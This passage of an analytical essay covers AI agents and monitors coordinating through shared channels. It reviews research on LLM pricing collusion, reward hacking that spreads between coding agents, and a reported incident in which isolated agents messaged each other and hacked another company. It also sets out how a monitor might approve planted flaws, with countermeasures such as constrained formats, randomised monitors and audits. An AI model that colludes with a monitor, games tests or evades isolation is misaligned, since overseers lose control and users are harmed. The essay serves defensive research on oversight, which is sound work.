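where p is the probability of a yes. AirTran's answer raised Delta's estimate of the chance of a match from 50 to 90 percent, which lowers the entropy from one bit to 0.47 bits. By this measure, about half a bit was enough to make the fee look worthwhile.

The answer could be that short because the analyst's question had already told everyone on the call what it was about.

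### When a limit on information does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt says that a designer can infer a limit on harm from a limit on information if they can establish any one of three conditions.

The first is that the sender isn't strategic. Suppose a bug in the tax program reveals one of 1,000 entries in the accounts at random, and leaking only one of them would do any damage, costing the company $1 million. The average loss is $1,000. A program that deliberately chose the damaging entry would cost the company the full $1 million while leaking no more information.

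This condition must also cover whoever wrote the program. Schroeder de Witt treats an ordinary program as having no reason to prefer a credit score to any other fragment of the data, but Lampson was worried about a program leaking to its owner, who can decide in advance what it should look for. Millen likewise describes the typical attack as somebody planting a program that finds and leaks sensitive data. AI agents make the problem worse because they can choose what to reveal after seeing the data, without anybody planning it, and for an untrusted model the condition fails almost by definition.

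Alternatively, the sender and the receiver may lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact. If the owner of the tax program sees an odd number of cents but doesn't know what it stands for, the bit is useless to him. The FCC's decision to hide bidders' names in 2008 worked partly this way, because the target of a retaliatory bid couldn't tell who had made it or why.

Retaliation then dropped, which is consistent with the condition. Even by Bajari and Yeo's loosest test, retaliation per bid was about 60 percent lower than in 2006. Shared knowledge is harder to remove when two AI models have learned from much of the same text. A designer would have to show that the models have no suitable focal point in common.

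The last condition is that the residual capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact the parties could communicate. This works well when a secret is long and knowing part of it is useless. If 10 bits of a 512-bit key leak, an attacker still has 2⁵⁰² possibilities to try. The condition is much harder to meet when the harmful fact is short, such as a diagnosis. If 1 percent of patients have an illness, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only 0.08 bits. A channel that can carry a single clear yes or no has a capacity of 1 bit, about 12 times as much.

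A channel may still carry too much information even when its capacity is below the entropy of the fact being hidden. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, and noise reduces the channel to half a bit. The receiver can't be certain of the fact but can still guess it correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the channel. Similarly, Delta learned only half of the one bit it was missing and approved the fee anyway. Designers would be safer using the stricter requirement Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the note, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

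They also have to count every message. If a monitor could pass an agent only a hundredth of a bit with each verdict, it could still pass up to 10 bits over 1,000 verdicts. In practice it could pass more, because a verdict of "approved" or "rejected" can itself carry up to one bit, and the monitor has to give verdicts to do its job.

### How much harm can one bit do?

Alvim and colleagues' Miracle Theorem limits how much a message can help an attacker who gains something from a good guess and loses nothing from a bad one. A one-bit message, which can take only two forms, can at most double his expected gain, whatever fact the sender chooses to reveal. Each additional bit doubles this limit. A thief with one attempt at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and a one-bit tip from an accomplice can raise this only to 2 in 10,000.

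A limit on information implies some limit on harm if the designer knows how much damage the receiver could expect to do without any message. One bit is dangerous when the receiver could already expect to do substantial damage without it, for example when a blackmailer has a 50% chance of guessing a secret that would ruin his victim.

One bit can also be dangerous when the receiver would lose something by acting on a wrong guess. Suppose Ada and Ben are sure of each other, but neither knows whether there is a market on Sunday. If the chance of one is 49 percent, opening is worth 0.49 × 4 − 0.51 × 6 = −1.1, so they stay closed and earn nothing. A bell that rings only on market Sundays gives them one bit, and they now earn 0.49 × 4 = 1.96 on average. The bell has done much more than double their earnings, because without it they had none. (The theorem still holds if gains are measured from the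 worst possible result, a loss of 6.)

Fear of acting alone often keeps parties from coordinating. For instance, an agent that sabotages its work risks being caught if the monitor doesn't cover for it. When this fear is the only obstacle, a short message can remove it.

### Whether the parties want the same thing

Schroeder de Witt argues that, in the worst case, one bit can be enough to bring about a very harmful outcome, but does not establish how often this would happen. The argument also assumes that both parties want that outcome or are at least willing to help bring it about. This is a natural assumption for Lampson's service, because the program belongs to the person it leaks to. It is less certain for an agent and a monitor. If the monitor would report sabotage rather than hide it, a signal from the agent only makes the sabotage easier to find.

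He writes that the problem comes mainly from models being capable, whether or not they are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Capable models are better at coordinating. But he also accepts that the customer could be safe if the agents' goals kept them from harmful outcomes, so capability alone isn't enough to cause the harm.

Schroeder de Witt doubts that a more capable overseer would make up for more capable agents. He expects the overseer to get better mainly at watching channels and reducing their capacity, while the agents get better at using the capacity that remains. He also thinks capable agents may be able to communicate without a monitor noticing. This may be too pessimistic, because a more capable overseer could also get better at working out which facts would do the most damage and withholding them from the agent wherever the job doesn't require them. That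 wouldn't help in the tax example, since the program needs the accounts.

Parts of the argument predate the note. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) proposed judging a leak by the damage it lets an attacker do. It points out that revealing your mother's maiden name is more dangerous than revealing your grandmother's, because banks often ask for your mother's on the phone. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* goes further and measures a leak by the worst case over every function of the secret that an attacker might want to guess.

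Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that earlier work had already shown that leakage and harm can diverge. He says his contribution is to apply this to confinement, where the agents themselves choose what to reveal. The existing mathematics covers more of that choice than he suggests, since the Miracle Theorem holds no matter what the attacker values. But the theorem treats the attacker as a single guesser and doesn't explain how two parties settle on the same question without discussing it.

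Nobody seems to have published a reply to the note. It contains no experiments of its own, and some of the evidence it cites for its assumptions comes from a paper that hadn't yet appeared. Its account of focal points is plausible for people, but experiments are needed to test whether two AI models would settle on the same damaging fact and then both act on it.

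## Do AI agents coordinate without a private channel?

Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated markets. Each AI agent sets the price for one firm and sees what the other firms charged, but has no other way to communicate with them. In other experiments, agents that write software could read each other's work. In both settings, agents often ended up doing the same objectionable thing, but much of it wasn't coordination.

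### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, an older AI method that involves no language. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each recent combination of prices and a column for each price it could charge next. The cell Q(s, a) holds its estimate of the total future profit from charging price a after seeing prices s. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

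new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a program's estimate for charging $4 is 50, and it charges $4, earns a profit of 5, and moves to a row whose highest estimate is 52. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (5 + 49.4), or 50.44. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

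The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had told them to punish price cuts. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

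High prices alone wouldn't have proved collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. In an earlier study of firms choosing how much to produce, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that programs with no memory and no concern for the future held back output even more than far-sighted ones did, although programs without a memory can't punish cheating. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked how their programs responded to undercutting.

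The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, which would take centuries at one price change a day. They began raising prices much earlier, however.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The researchers also made sure that the agents' messages weren't used to train the model, because such training could have given the agents an indirect way to communicate.

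Both sets of instructions told the agent to maximize long-run profit, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated the goal of making a profit, while the other said that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given the first set charged more and made profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

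The agents wrote plans for themselves between periods, and some of these plans warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings mattered, the researchers rewound runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. In the original runs, agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. So the agents apparently kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war.

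Collusion between such agents can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two agents told to value future profit charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10 percent when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about the market. With three agents that valued future profit, the increase was 36 percent, but it was 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

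In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, run by the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33, and a price of 2.05 would have given the sellers the highest total profit.

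| Sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

In the last column, 0 percent is the profit from competing and 100 percent is the profit a monopolist would make. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which left the sellers with less profit than if they had competed and the customers worse off than under a competent cartel.

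Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. They had no prices to respond to yet, so they matched because they were copies of the same model. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

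Some of the high prices in Lee's markets may also have come from habit. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, one could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. After the first 30 periods, however, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about a fifth of the time, down from about half, so undercutting carried little risk of punishment. Customers paid the high prices either way, but by the standard that Calvano and colleagues used, this is weaker evidence of collusion than the prices suggest.

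Using different models didn't reliably lower prices. Mixed markets captured 31 percent of the possible gain on average, compared with 40 percent for markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with all four models looked much more competitive, but that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee tested.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. Lee cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Delta now says it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. But Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing so recently that researchers have little public data.

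### Copies that bid alike

Copies of a model can also cost a seller money when none of their bids looks suspicious. Suppose two bidders each offer a random amount between $0 and $1 in an auction, and the winner pays the higher bid. If they choose independently, the winning bid averages about 67 cents. If they always choose the same amount, it averages 50 cents. Each bidder's bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so an auditor who examines one bidder at a time can't detect the difference, no matter how many bids they collect.

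Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, looked for this pattern in 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different sets of instructions and had the resulting 60 agents bid for 200 rounds without communicating. Then they removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the details of the order on sale. What remained had a correlation of 0.053 between two agents running the same model, and 0.0001 between agents running different models. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the bids rise and fall together perfectly.)

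The difference is clear but small. If the unpredictable parts of two bids follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.053 lowers the average winning bid by only about 1.5 percent of their standard deviation. The effect depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Xu and colleagues found the 0.053 correlation at a temperature of 0.3 and no correlation at 1.0. But Lee ran his models at 1.0 and every Gemini seller still opened at 3.00, so randomness doesn't always stop agents from making the same choice.

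They also examined real bids in an auction on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where some pairs of bidders made bids that moved almost together. Many of these pairs were one operator bidding under several names, which is lawful. The auction shows that such patterns are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show how common they are among AI agents, because none of the bidders was a language model.

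### Agents that see each other's work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed by tailoring its code to the tests. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

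When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents cheated, mostly because the instructions mentioned that passing code would be accepted. Teams with only honest work in their record probably had problems that tempted fewer agents to cheat. Another experiment avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats. There, one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent.

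Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent of agents over three further rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. So how far cheating spreads must depend heavily on the task.

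Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents that saw it cheated. In another, agents saw a record of an accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the agent responsible. The note lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

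Agents could also use the shared channel to warn each other. When the cheat had no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, and 18 of 84 cheated after an honest teammate posted one in the team chat. Warnings worked much less well when the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of agents cheating despite one. Vaid also cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which agents reported a cheat to the whole group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

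*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating can also pass between different models through shared code, memory and plans. Hu and colleagues trained some agents in a way that led them to cheat, then showed those agents' work to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85 percent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. Vaid found nearly the opposite with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model he tested became more likely to cheat. A model's resistance in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about the developer's other models or about other kinds of cheating.

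### Copying without coordinating

Ada opens her bakery on a Sunday only if she expects Ben to open his café. Vaid's agents had no such reason to care what their teammates would do, because each agent's code passed or failed on its own. They were imitating each other, which doesn't require expecting the others to do their part.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives other agents permission and shows them a method that works. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labelled as accepted in the record, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected.

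One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing for coordination. When the cheater itself recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. By contrast, a promise from Ben to open would have made a big difference to Ada.

The matching bids that Xu et al. found weren't coordination either. A bidder that knew about the shared part of the bids could have done better by bidding differently, and would not have been punished for it in the auction. The pricing agents in Calvano et al. and Fish et al. are the best candidates for real coordination, because they responded to their rivals' actions and seem to have set prices with those responses in mind.

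Imitation can do as much harm as coordination, but designers have to address it differently. Making agents unsure of each other may stop them from coordinating, but it won't stop an agent from using a method it has already seen and can now carry out alone.

### How AI agents differ from firms and campaigns

Campaign staff and super PACs had to meet after an election to agree on what a red box meant, but copies of one model can start with the same habits without communicating, as the opening prices in Lee's markets show. These shared habits may not benefit them. The Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00 would have done better if they had communicated.

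Legal penalties also don't reach AI agents directly. Executives seem to have told analysts more in private after the SEC lost the Siebel case, when they had less to fear. An agent has no money or career to lose, so a fine can affect it only through the people who build or use it. Regulators are trying to pressure those people. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies this year that "'The model did it' is not compliance". In Vaid's experiment, telling agents that a cheater had been penalized reduced copying, but most still cheated.

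Designers have much more power over AI agents than regulators have over firms, since they can rerun an interaction with one thing changed. Fish and colleagues rewound their markets and changed one agent's plan, Vaid changed only one label in a shared record, and Lee swapped one company's model for another's. Experiments like these can show which part of a channel makes agents misbehave. Nobody can rerun October 2008 to see whether Delta would have introduced its bag fee if AirTran's chief executive had refused to answer the analyst, and antitrust scholars still disagree about whether airlines' remarks on capacity had any effect.

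A designer also isn't bound by the First Amendment, which required Maine's ethics commission to leave candidates free to publish their positions. An AI agent has no legal right to write in a team's record, so the designer can remove an entry, or the whole record, if the work can go on without it.

Logs are less informative than they might seem, though. Designers can read everything an agent writes, but its stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour, so Lee treats his agents' notes only as descriptions. Xu and colleagues also could not have detected matching bids from a single agent's log and had to compare agents with each other. Small changes in the wording of instructions can have unexpected effects too. Whoever wrote the milder of the two instructions in the study by Fish and colleagues might never have guessed that it would lead to higher prices.

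### The case against inevitable collusion

Some researchers assume that very capable AI systems would always collude against people, so that using one to check another would be pointless. Eric Drexler disputes this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from his 2019 report on advanced AI. He thinks collusion is easiest under these conditions:

- There are few parties, and they are similar.
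- They can communicate freely.
- They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do.
- The scheme still works if somebody refuses to join.
- Everyone knows that all of this is true.

Drexler argues that designers can reverse most of these conditions, and often have practical reasons to do so anyway. Several different systems competing to propose a plan will probably produce a better plan than a single system would. Several critics will find more mistakes than a single critic, and any of them could expose a deception. An AI system that expects to be exposed has little to gain from trying to deceive people, even if it cares only about itself.

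Drexler only has to show that designers can build groups of AI systems that wouldn't cooperate even if all of them stood to gain, for instance by giving the members conflicting goals and too little knowledge of each other to rely on a deal. A common reply is that systems far more intelligent than people would find some way to cooperate, which may be true of some groups but doesn't have to be true of every group designers could build.

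The pricing experiments partly support Drexler. In the market that Keppo and colleagues built, five sellers set nearly competitive prices, and differences in patience and information also weakened collusion. But Lee found that two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully than any other combination. Lee's sellers all had the same goal, however, whereas Drexler wants some systems to be assigned to find fault with others, so buying models from different companies achieves only part of the diversity he has in mind.

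His argument also doesn't cover imitation, which can become more likely as a group grows. If each agent independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 25 percent in a team of four and 69 percent in a team of sixteen. One accepted cheat in a shared record may then be enough to lead most of the other agents to copy it.

### From simulated markets to monitors

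An agent and a single monitor meet several of the conditions Drexler considers favourable to collusion. But the market experiments don't show that such a pair would collude, because sellers have an obvious reason to want high prices, while a monitor may have no reason to hide the agent's cheating.

Vaid's reviewer experiment is more relevant here than any of the markets. The reviewer ran the same model as the agents whose work it checked, but it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, so sharing a model wasn't enough to make it approve their cheating. However, the experiment used one fairly obvious kind of cheating and gave the reviewer no incentive to approve it. The result may not hold for a more capable model with its own aims.

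Monitors can also fail without siding with anyone if they make the same mistakes as the agent. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Spiro (2026) in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They think the errors were correlated because competent forecasters all aim at the same truth, while bidders have no right answer to converge on. Checking code is more like forecasting because it has right answers, so a monitor from a different company could still miss a bug that the agent missed.

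## Which restrictions on AI agents and monitors can work when a shared channel stays open?

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent write its payment software. The agent submits 1,000 changes a week, and a second model, the monitor, approves or rejects each one. The shop's engineers can read only 50 of them. The agent adds a flaw that sends some refunds to the wrong account, and the monitor notices the flaw but approves the change anyway. The shop can't prevent this by separating the two models completely, because both have to read the same files.

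A January 2026 paper by Idowu and colleagues covers most of the restrictions the shop could try. It pairs measures people use against collusion with measures for groups of AI agents, but it is conceptual and tests none of the restrictions. The evidence on how well these might work comes mainly from firms, bidders and campaigns, and from the few experiments on agents.

### Banning direct messages

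The shop can prevent the models from messaging each other. They then can't ask each other questions or haggle, which rules out most of the complicated schemes that price-fixers arrange by phone.

But the refund scheme is simple and needs only the monitor's approval, much as Delta needed only a matching fee from AirTran. The code, its comments and the monitor's verdicts all remain open as channels, and they may be enough to coordinate it.

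The ban does little harm when there are only two models. If the monitor wants to know why the agent did something, it can ask in the review record, where the engineers can read the question. The ban does more harm to larger teams. In its technical report on a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI says it trains its most capable models to communicate through an approved tool so that they can divide up work and finish faster. It believes this training also made agents more likely to look for each other when they didn't have the tool. A designer who wants isolated agents may therefore have to change how the agents are trained as well as what they can reach.

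The ban also has to cover every route. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of them then attacked another company, Hugging Face, in what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as a coordinated hack lasting several days. OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access, but concluded that this isn't enough if they can reach shared services with wider access.

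### Banning kinds of content

The shop could let the agent describe what a change does but forbid it to comment on how the monitor should judge the change. It could also remove labels such as "accepted" from old code in the shared record. Vaid's agents copied a cheat more often when it had that label, and the monitor can do its job without the label.

The European Commission applied a content rule to container shipping companies, which had been signalling future price increases through public announcements. Idowu and colleagues recount that in 2016 the Commission accepted the companies' commitment to stop publishing non-binding price intentions, and didn't fine them. Customers can't rely on non-binding announcements anyway, so the rule took little from them while making rivals less sure of each other's plans.

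The shop can enforce a content rule more easily than the Commission can, because a program can remove all comments from the code and standardize its layout before the monitor sees it. Nobody has to decide what a comment was for.

Comments explain why code is the way it is, so a monitor that can't see them may reject sound code or fail to notice that a change doesn't do what the agent said it would. A strict filter would also remove honest warnings, which Vaid found can reduce cheating. The shop could compromise by having the monitor record a verdict on the code alone before reading the comments.

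The agent still chooses how to write the code itself, just as American Airlines could still choose travel dates after the government restricted ticket dates. Content rules are most useful for removing material that nobody needs.

### A small fixed format

The shop could replace the monitor's written comments with a form. The monitor either approves the change or rejects it with one of ten reasons and a line number. If a change has 300 lines, the form allows 3,001 answers, so each answer carries at most 11.6 bits. A free comment of 100 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024, can carry up to 1,000 bits.

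The form makes it much harder for the monitor to tell the agent what it will let through. The agent can still send messages to the monitor, because it has to deliver whole programs and can send messages through them. Similarly, the FCC's bid menus still let bidders signal through their choice of which licences to bid on.

The form also can't make an approval honest. The monitor does harm by writing "approved", and the shop can't remove that word from the form. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions for inferring low harm from low capacity, and none of them clearly holds here. Both models may be strategic, they may share a lot of knowledge, and the harmful message is only one bit long.

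An agent that reads only "missing check, line 212" will probably need more attempts to fix its code than one that gets a full explanation. The engineers also need explanations, but the monitor can write those separately and send the agent only the form.

### Hiding the monitor and delaying its answers

Suppose the shop has four different monitors and picks one at random for each change, without telling the agent which. If only one would cover for the agent, the agent has a 25 percent chance of getting it. Ada wouldn't have opened her bakery at those odds. Nobody knows whether models weigh their chances like this, but the shop can at least lower their odds.

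This works only if the monitors differ. If all four are copies of the agent, the agent can make the same guess about each of them, much as Lee's Gemini sellers all chose the same opening price.

Human experience with hiding information is fairly encouraging. Retaliation between bidders became rarer when the FCC hid their names. Idowu and colleagues also cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who argued in 2002 that open ascending auctions help cartels because bidders can signal to each other and punish anyone who breaks their agreement. If bids are sealed, a cartel member can undercut the others and win the contract before they notice. Hiding monitors' identities may similarly protect one that reports an agent, because the agent can't tell which monitor to retaliate against.

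Delaying the monitor's answers is less promising. Colluding sellers need to see each other's prices quickly because each is tempted to undercut the rest. An agent and a monitor that both wanted the flaw to go through would have no such temptation, so they wouldn't need to check on each other. A delay would mainly slow the agent's attempts to learn by trial and error what the monitor approves.

Holding back verdicts for a week would also waste work, because the agent would submit another 1,000 changes in the meantime, some of them built on code that the monitor had rejected. The shop could instead pass rejected work to a fresh copy of the agent that has no memory of earlier verdicts. Government agencies similarly rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too familiar with the companies they inspect.

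### Judging purpose or effect

The shop could forbid the agent to write anything intended to influence the monitor, whether in a comment, a file name or the code. This rule covers every channel, but someone has to judge the agent's purpose. Maine's ethics commission had the same problem with redboxes, and had to rely on how specific the instructions were. The shop has more evidence because it can read the agent's notes. Suspicious notes are a good reason to investigate a change, but innocent-looking notes are a poor reason to approve it, because they may not show what caused the agent's behaviour.

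The shop can judge effects without knowing anyone's purpose. It can run thousands of refunds through a test copy of the new software and check that each goes to the right customer. The test catches the flaw whether the two models coordinated or the monitor missed it. A rule based on effects nearly eliminated collusion among the simulated pricing programs that Chica and colleagues studied.

But testing effects requires knowing the right answer, which is easy for a refund and much harder for a question such as whether the software is secure.

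The engineers can also reread a random sample of changes. Idowu and colleagues recommend combining random audits with audits triggered by suspicious behaviour. If they read 50 of the 1,000 changes, the engineers have a 5 percent chance of seeing any particular one. If ten changes contain flaws, the chance of seeing at least one of those ten is about 40 percent. Random audits can therefore expose a habit of making flawed changes but are unlikely to stop a single damaging one. If few enough changes affect where money goes, the engineers would do better to read all of those.

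AI developers already monitor behaviour across channels. In July 2026 OpenAI described a system that looks at an agent's whole session instead of one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a later, broader system, which covers everything OpenAI's Astra model does, uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time.

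### How leniency breaks up cartels

Leniency programmes usually reserve full immunity for the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Other members got smaller reductions, depending on how early and how much they cooperated.

Suppose two firms can each make another €50 million by continuing to collude. The authorities have a 20 percent chance of finding out on their own and fining each firm €100 million, so continuing is worth 50 − 20 = €30 million to each on average. Without leniency, neither has a reason to confess.

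With leniency, a firm that stays silent loses €100 million if the other confesses. A firm that confesses alone loses nothing but its future profits from the cartel. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses €50 million on average. If q is the chance that the other firm confesses, the two choices are worth, in millions of euros:

staying silent: 30(1 − q) − 100q = 30 − 130q

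confessing: −50q

Confessing is better once q exceeds 37.5 percent, so suspicion alone can break up the cartel, even if the authorities have no evidence.

The evidence from real cartels mostly favours leniency programmes, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), by Nathan Miller (not the Miller who studied airline fares), examined every cartel case that US prosecutors filed over 20 years. Its results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder, but his data ended in 2003, soon after a major reform of the programme.

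In laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, fewer cartels generally form when the rules include leniency, though in some experiments those that form charge higher prices.

In a theoretical model, Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, shows that when firms are patient, leniency has no effect and may even increase collusion. Firms can also exploit leniency. *Strategic leniency* (2020) describes how a firm might confess in order to punish a partner that has cheated, leave a cartel it no longer wants, or get rivals fined for a cartel that never existed.

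Even the number of confessions is hard to interpret. *Leniency Will Remain an Essential Part of …* (2019) discusses an apparent fall in leniency applications, especially in Europe. Some people thought leniency was declining, others saw a normal lull after investigations of particular industries, and the most optimistic thought there were fewer cartels to report because leniency had deterred them. If the shop's monitor stopped reporting anything, its silence would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

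### Can a reward for reporting mean anything to a model?

When AI developers speak of a reward, they usually mean a score used in training to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. If a developer gives a monitor high scores for correct reports, the monitor will probably report more often, whether or not it wants anything. An offer of immunity like the one made to MAN, by contrast, works only if the recipient wants to avoid punishment.

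A promise of reward is less certain to work on a monitor that has finished training. The monitor might respond because it has learned from human writing how people react to such promises, or because the reward would serve some aim of its own. Developers don't know an untrusted model's aims, so they can't calculate a figure like the 37.5 percent above.

Statements about consequences seem to have some influence on agents. Vaid's agents copied a cheat less often after reading that an audit had penalized the cheater. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, apparently without any reward. Training a monitor to report may therefore achieve more than promising it a later reward.

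Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to report a collusive pattern should escape sanctions, and that later reports should earn less leniency. They think this would work particularly well against tacit collusion, because each agent would constantly worry that the other might report it. That seems doubtful, because a firm that has only listened to a rival's earnings call has little to confess, whereas a truck maker can hand over emails and notes of meetings. Companies also disclosed more in public as leniency programs spread, which suggests that some coordination may have moved to public channels, where leniency is least effective. Idowu and colleagues also point out that an agent may have learned to collude without anything like awareness of it, and would then have nothing to report.

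Another proposal, by Banerjee (2023), doesn't require a confession. An authority promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers punish it by cutting theirs. Sellers then no longer need to fear punishment, so in theory they all compete and the authority never has to pay. The shop could borrow part of this idea by ensuring that an agent's complaint about an honest rejection never lowers the monitor's score.

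Rewarding a monitor for its reports can encourage false ones. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 changes contain planted flaws, and the monitor reports 4 of them along with 2 percent of the harmless changes. The engineers then get about 24 reports, and only one in six is correct. They have time to check them all, but a monitor rewarded for every report could soon send more than they can read. The shop should therefore reward only reports that an engineer has confirmed.

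Reports are easier to confirm here than in many of the cases that worry Idowu and colleagues, where an agent may only be able to offer an opaque summary or a probability as evidence. The shop's monitor can name a line of code or supply a failing test, and an engineer can check either in minutes. Agents could still take turns misbehaving and reporting each other to collect rewards, so the reward has to be too small to make this worthwhile.

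### Choosing models with less in common

The shop could buy its monitor from a different company than its agent. The two models would then share fewer of the habits that help them make matching guesses, and would be less likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose the agent's usual monitor and a second monitor each miss 10 percent of flaws. If their mistakes were independent, only 1 percent of flaws would get past both. If the second monitor missed half of the flaws that the first one missed, 5 percent would get past both.

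In the pricing experiments, however, mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion.

The French mobile phone market suggests that it matters whether a newcomer has a stake in the existing arrangement. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Bourreau and colleagues (2021), which found that three operators had coordinated to avoid offering low-cost plans. Free Mobile entered in 2012 with no expensive plans to protect, and the other three soon launched low-cost brands. A monitor trained to find faults is somewhat like Free Mobile. One trained mainly to get software finished may let faults pass, whoever made the monitor.

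Pairing an agent with a monitor from a different company can cost more and perform worse. The best available monitor may come from the same company as the agent, and using another company's model may mean showing that company the shop's payment code. The shop also has to test each new pair, since results from one pair may not apply to another.

### Limiting what the pair can do

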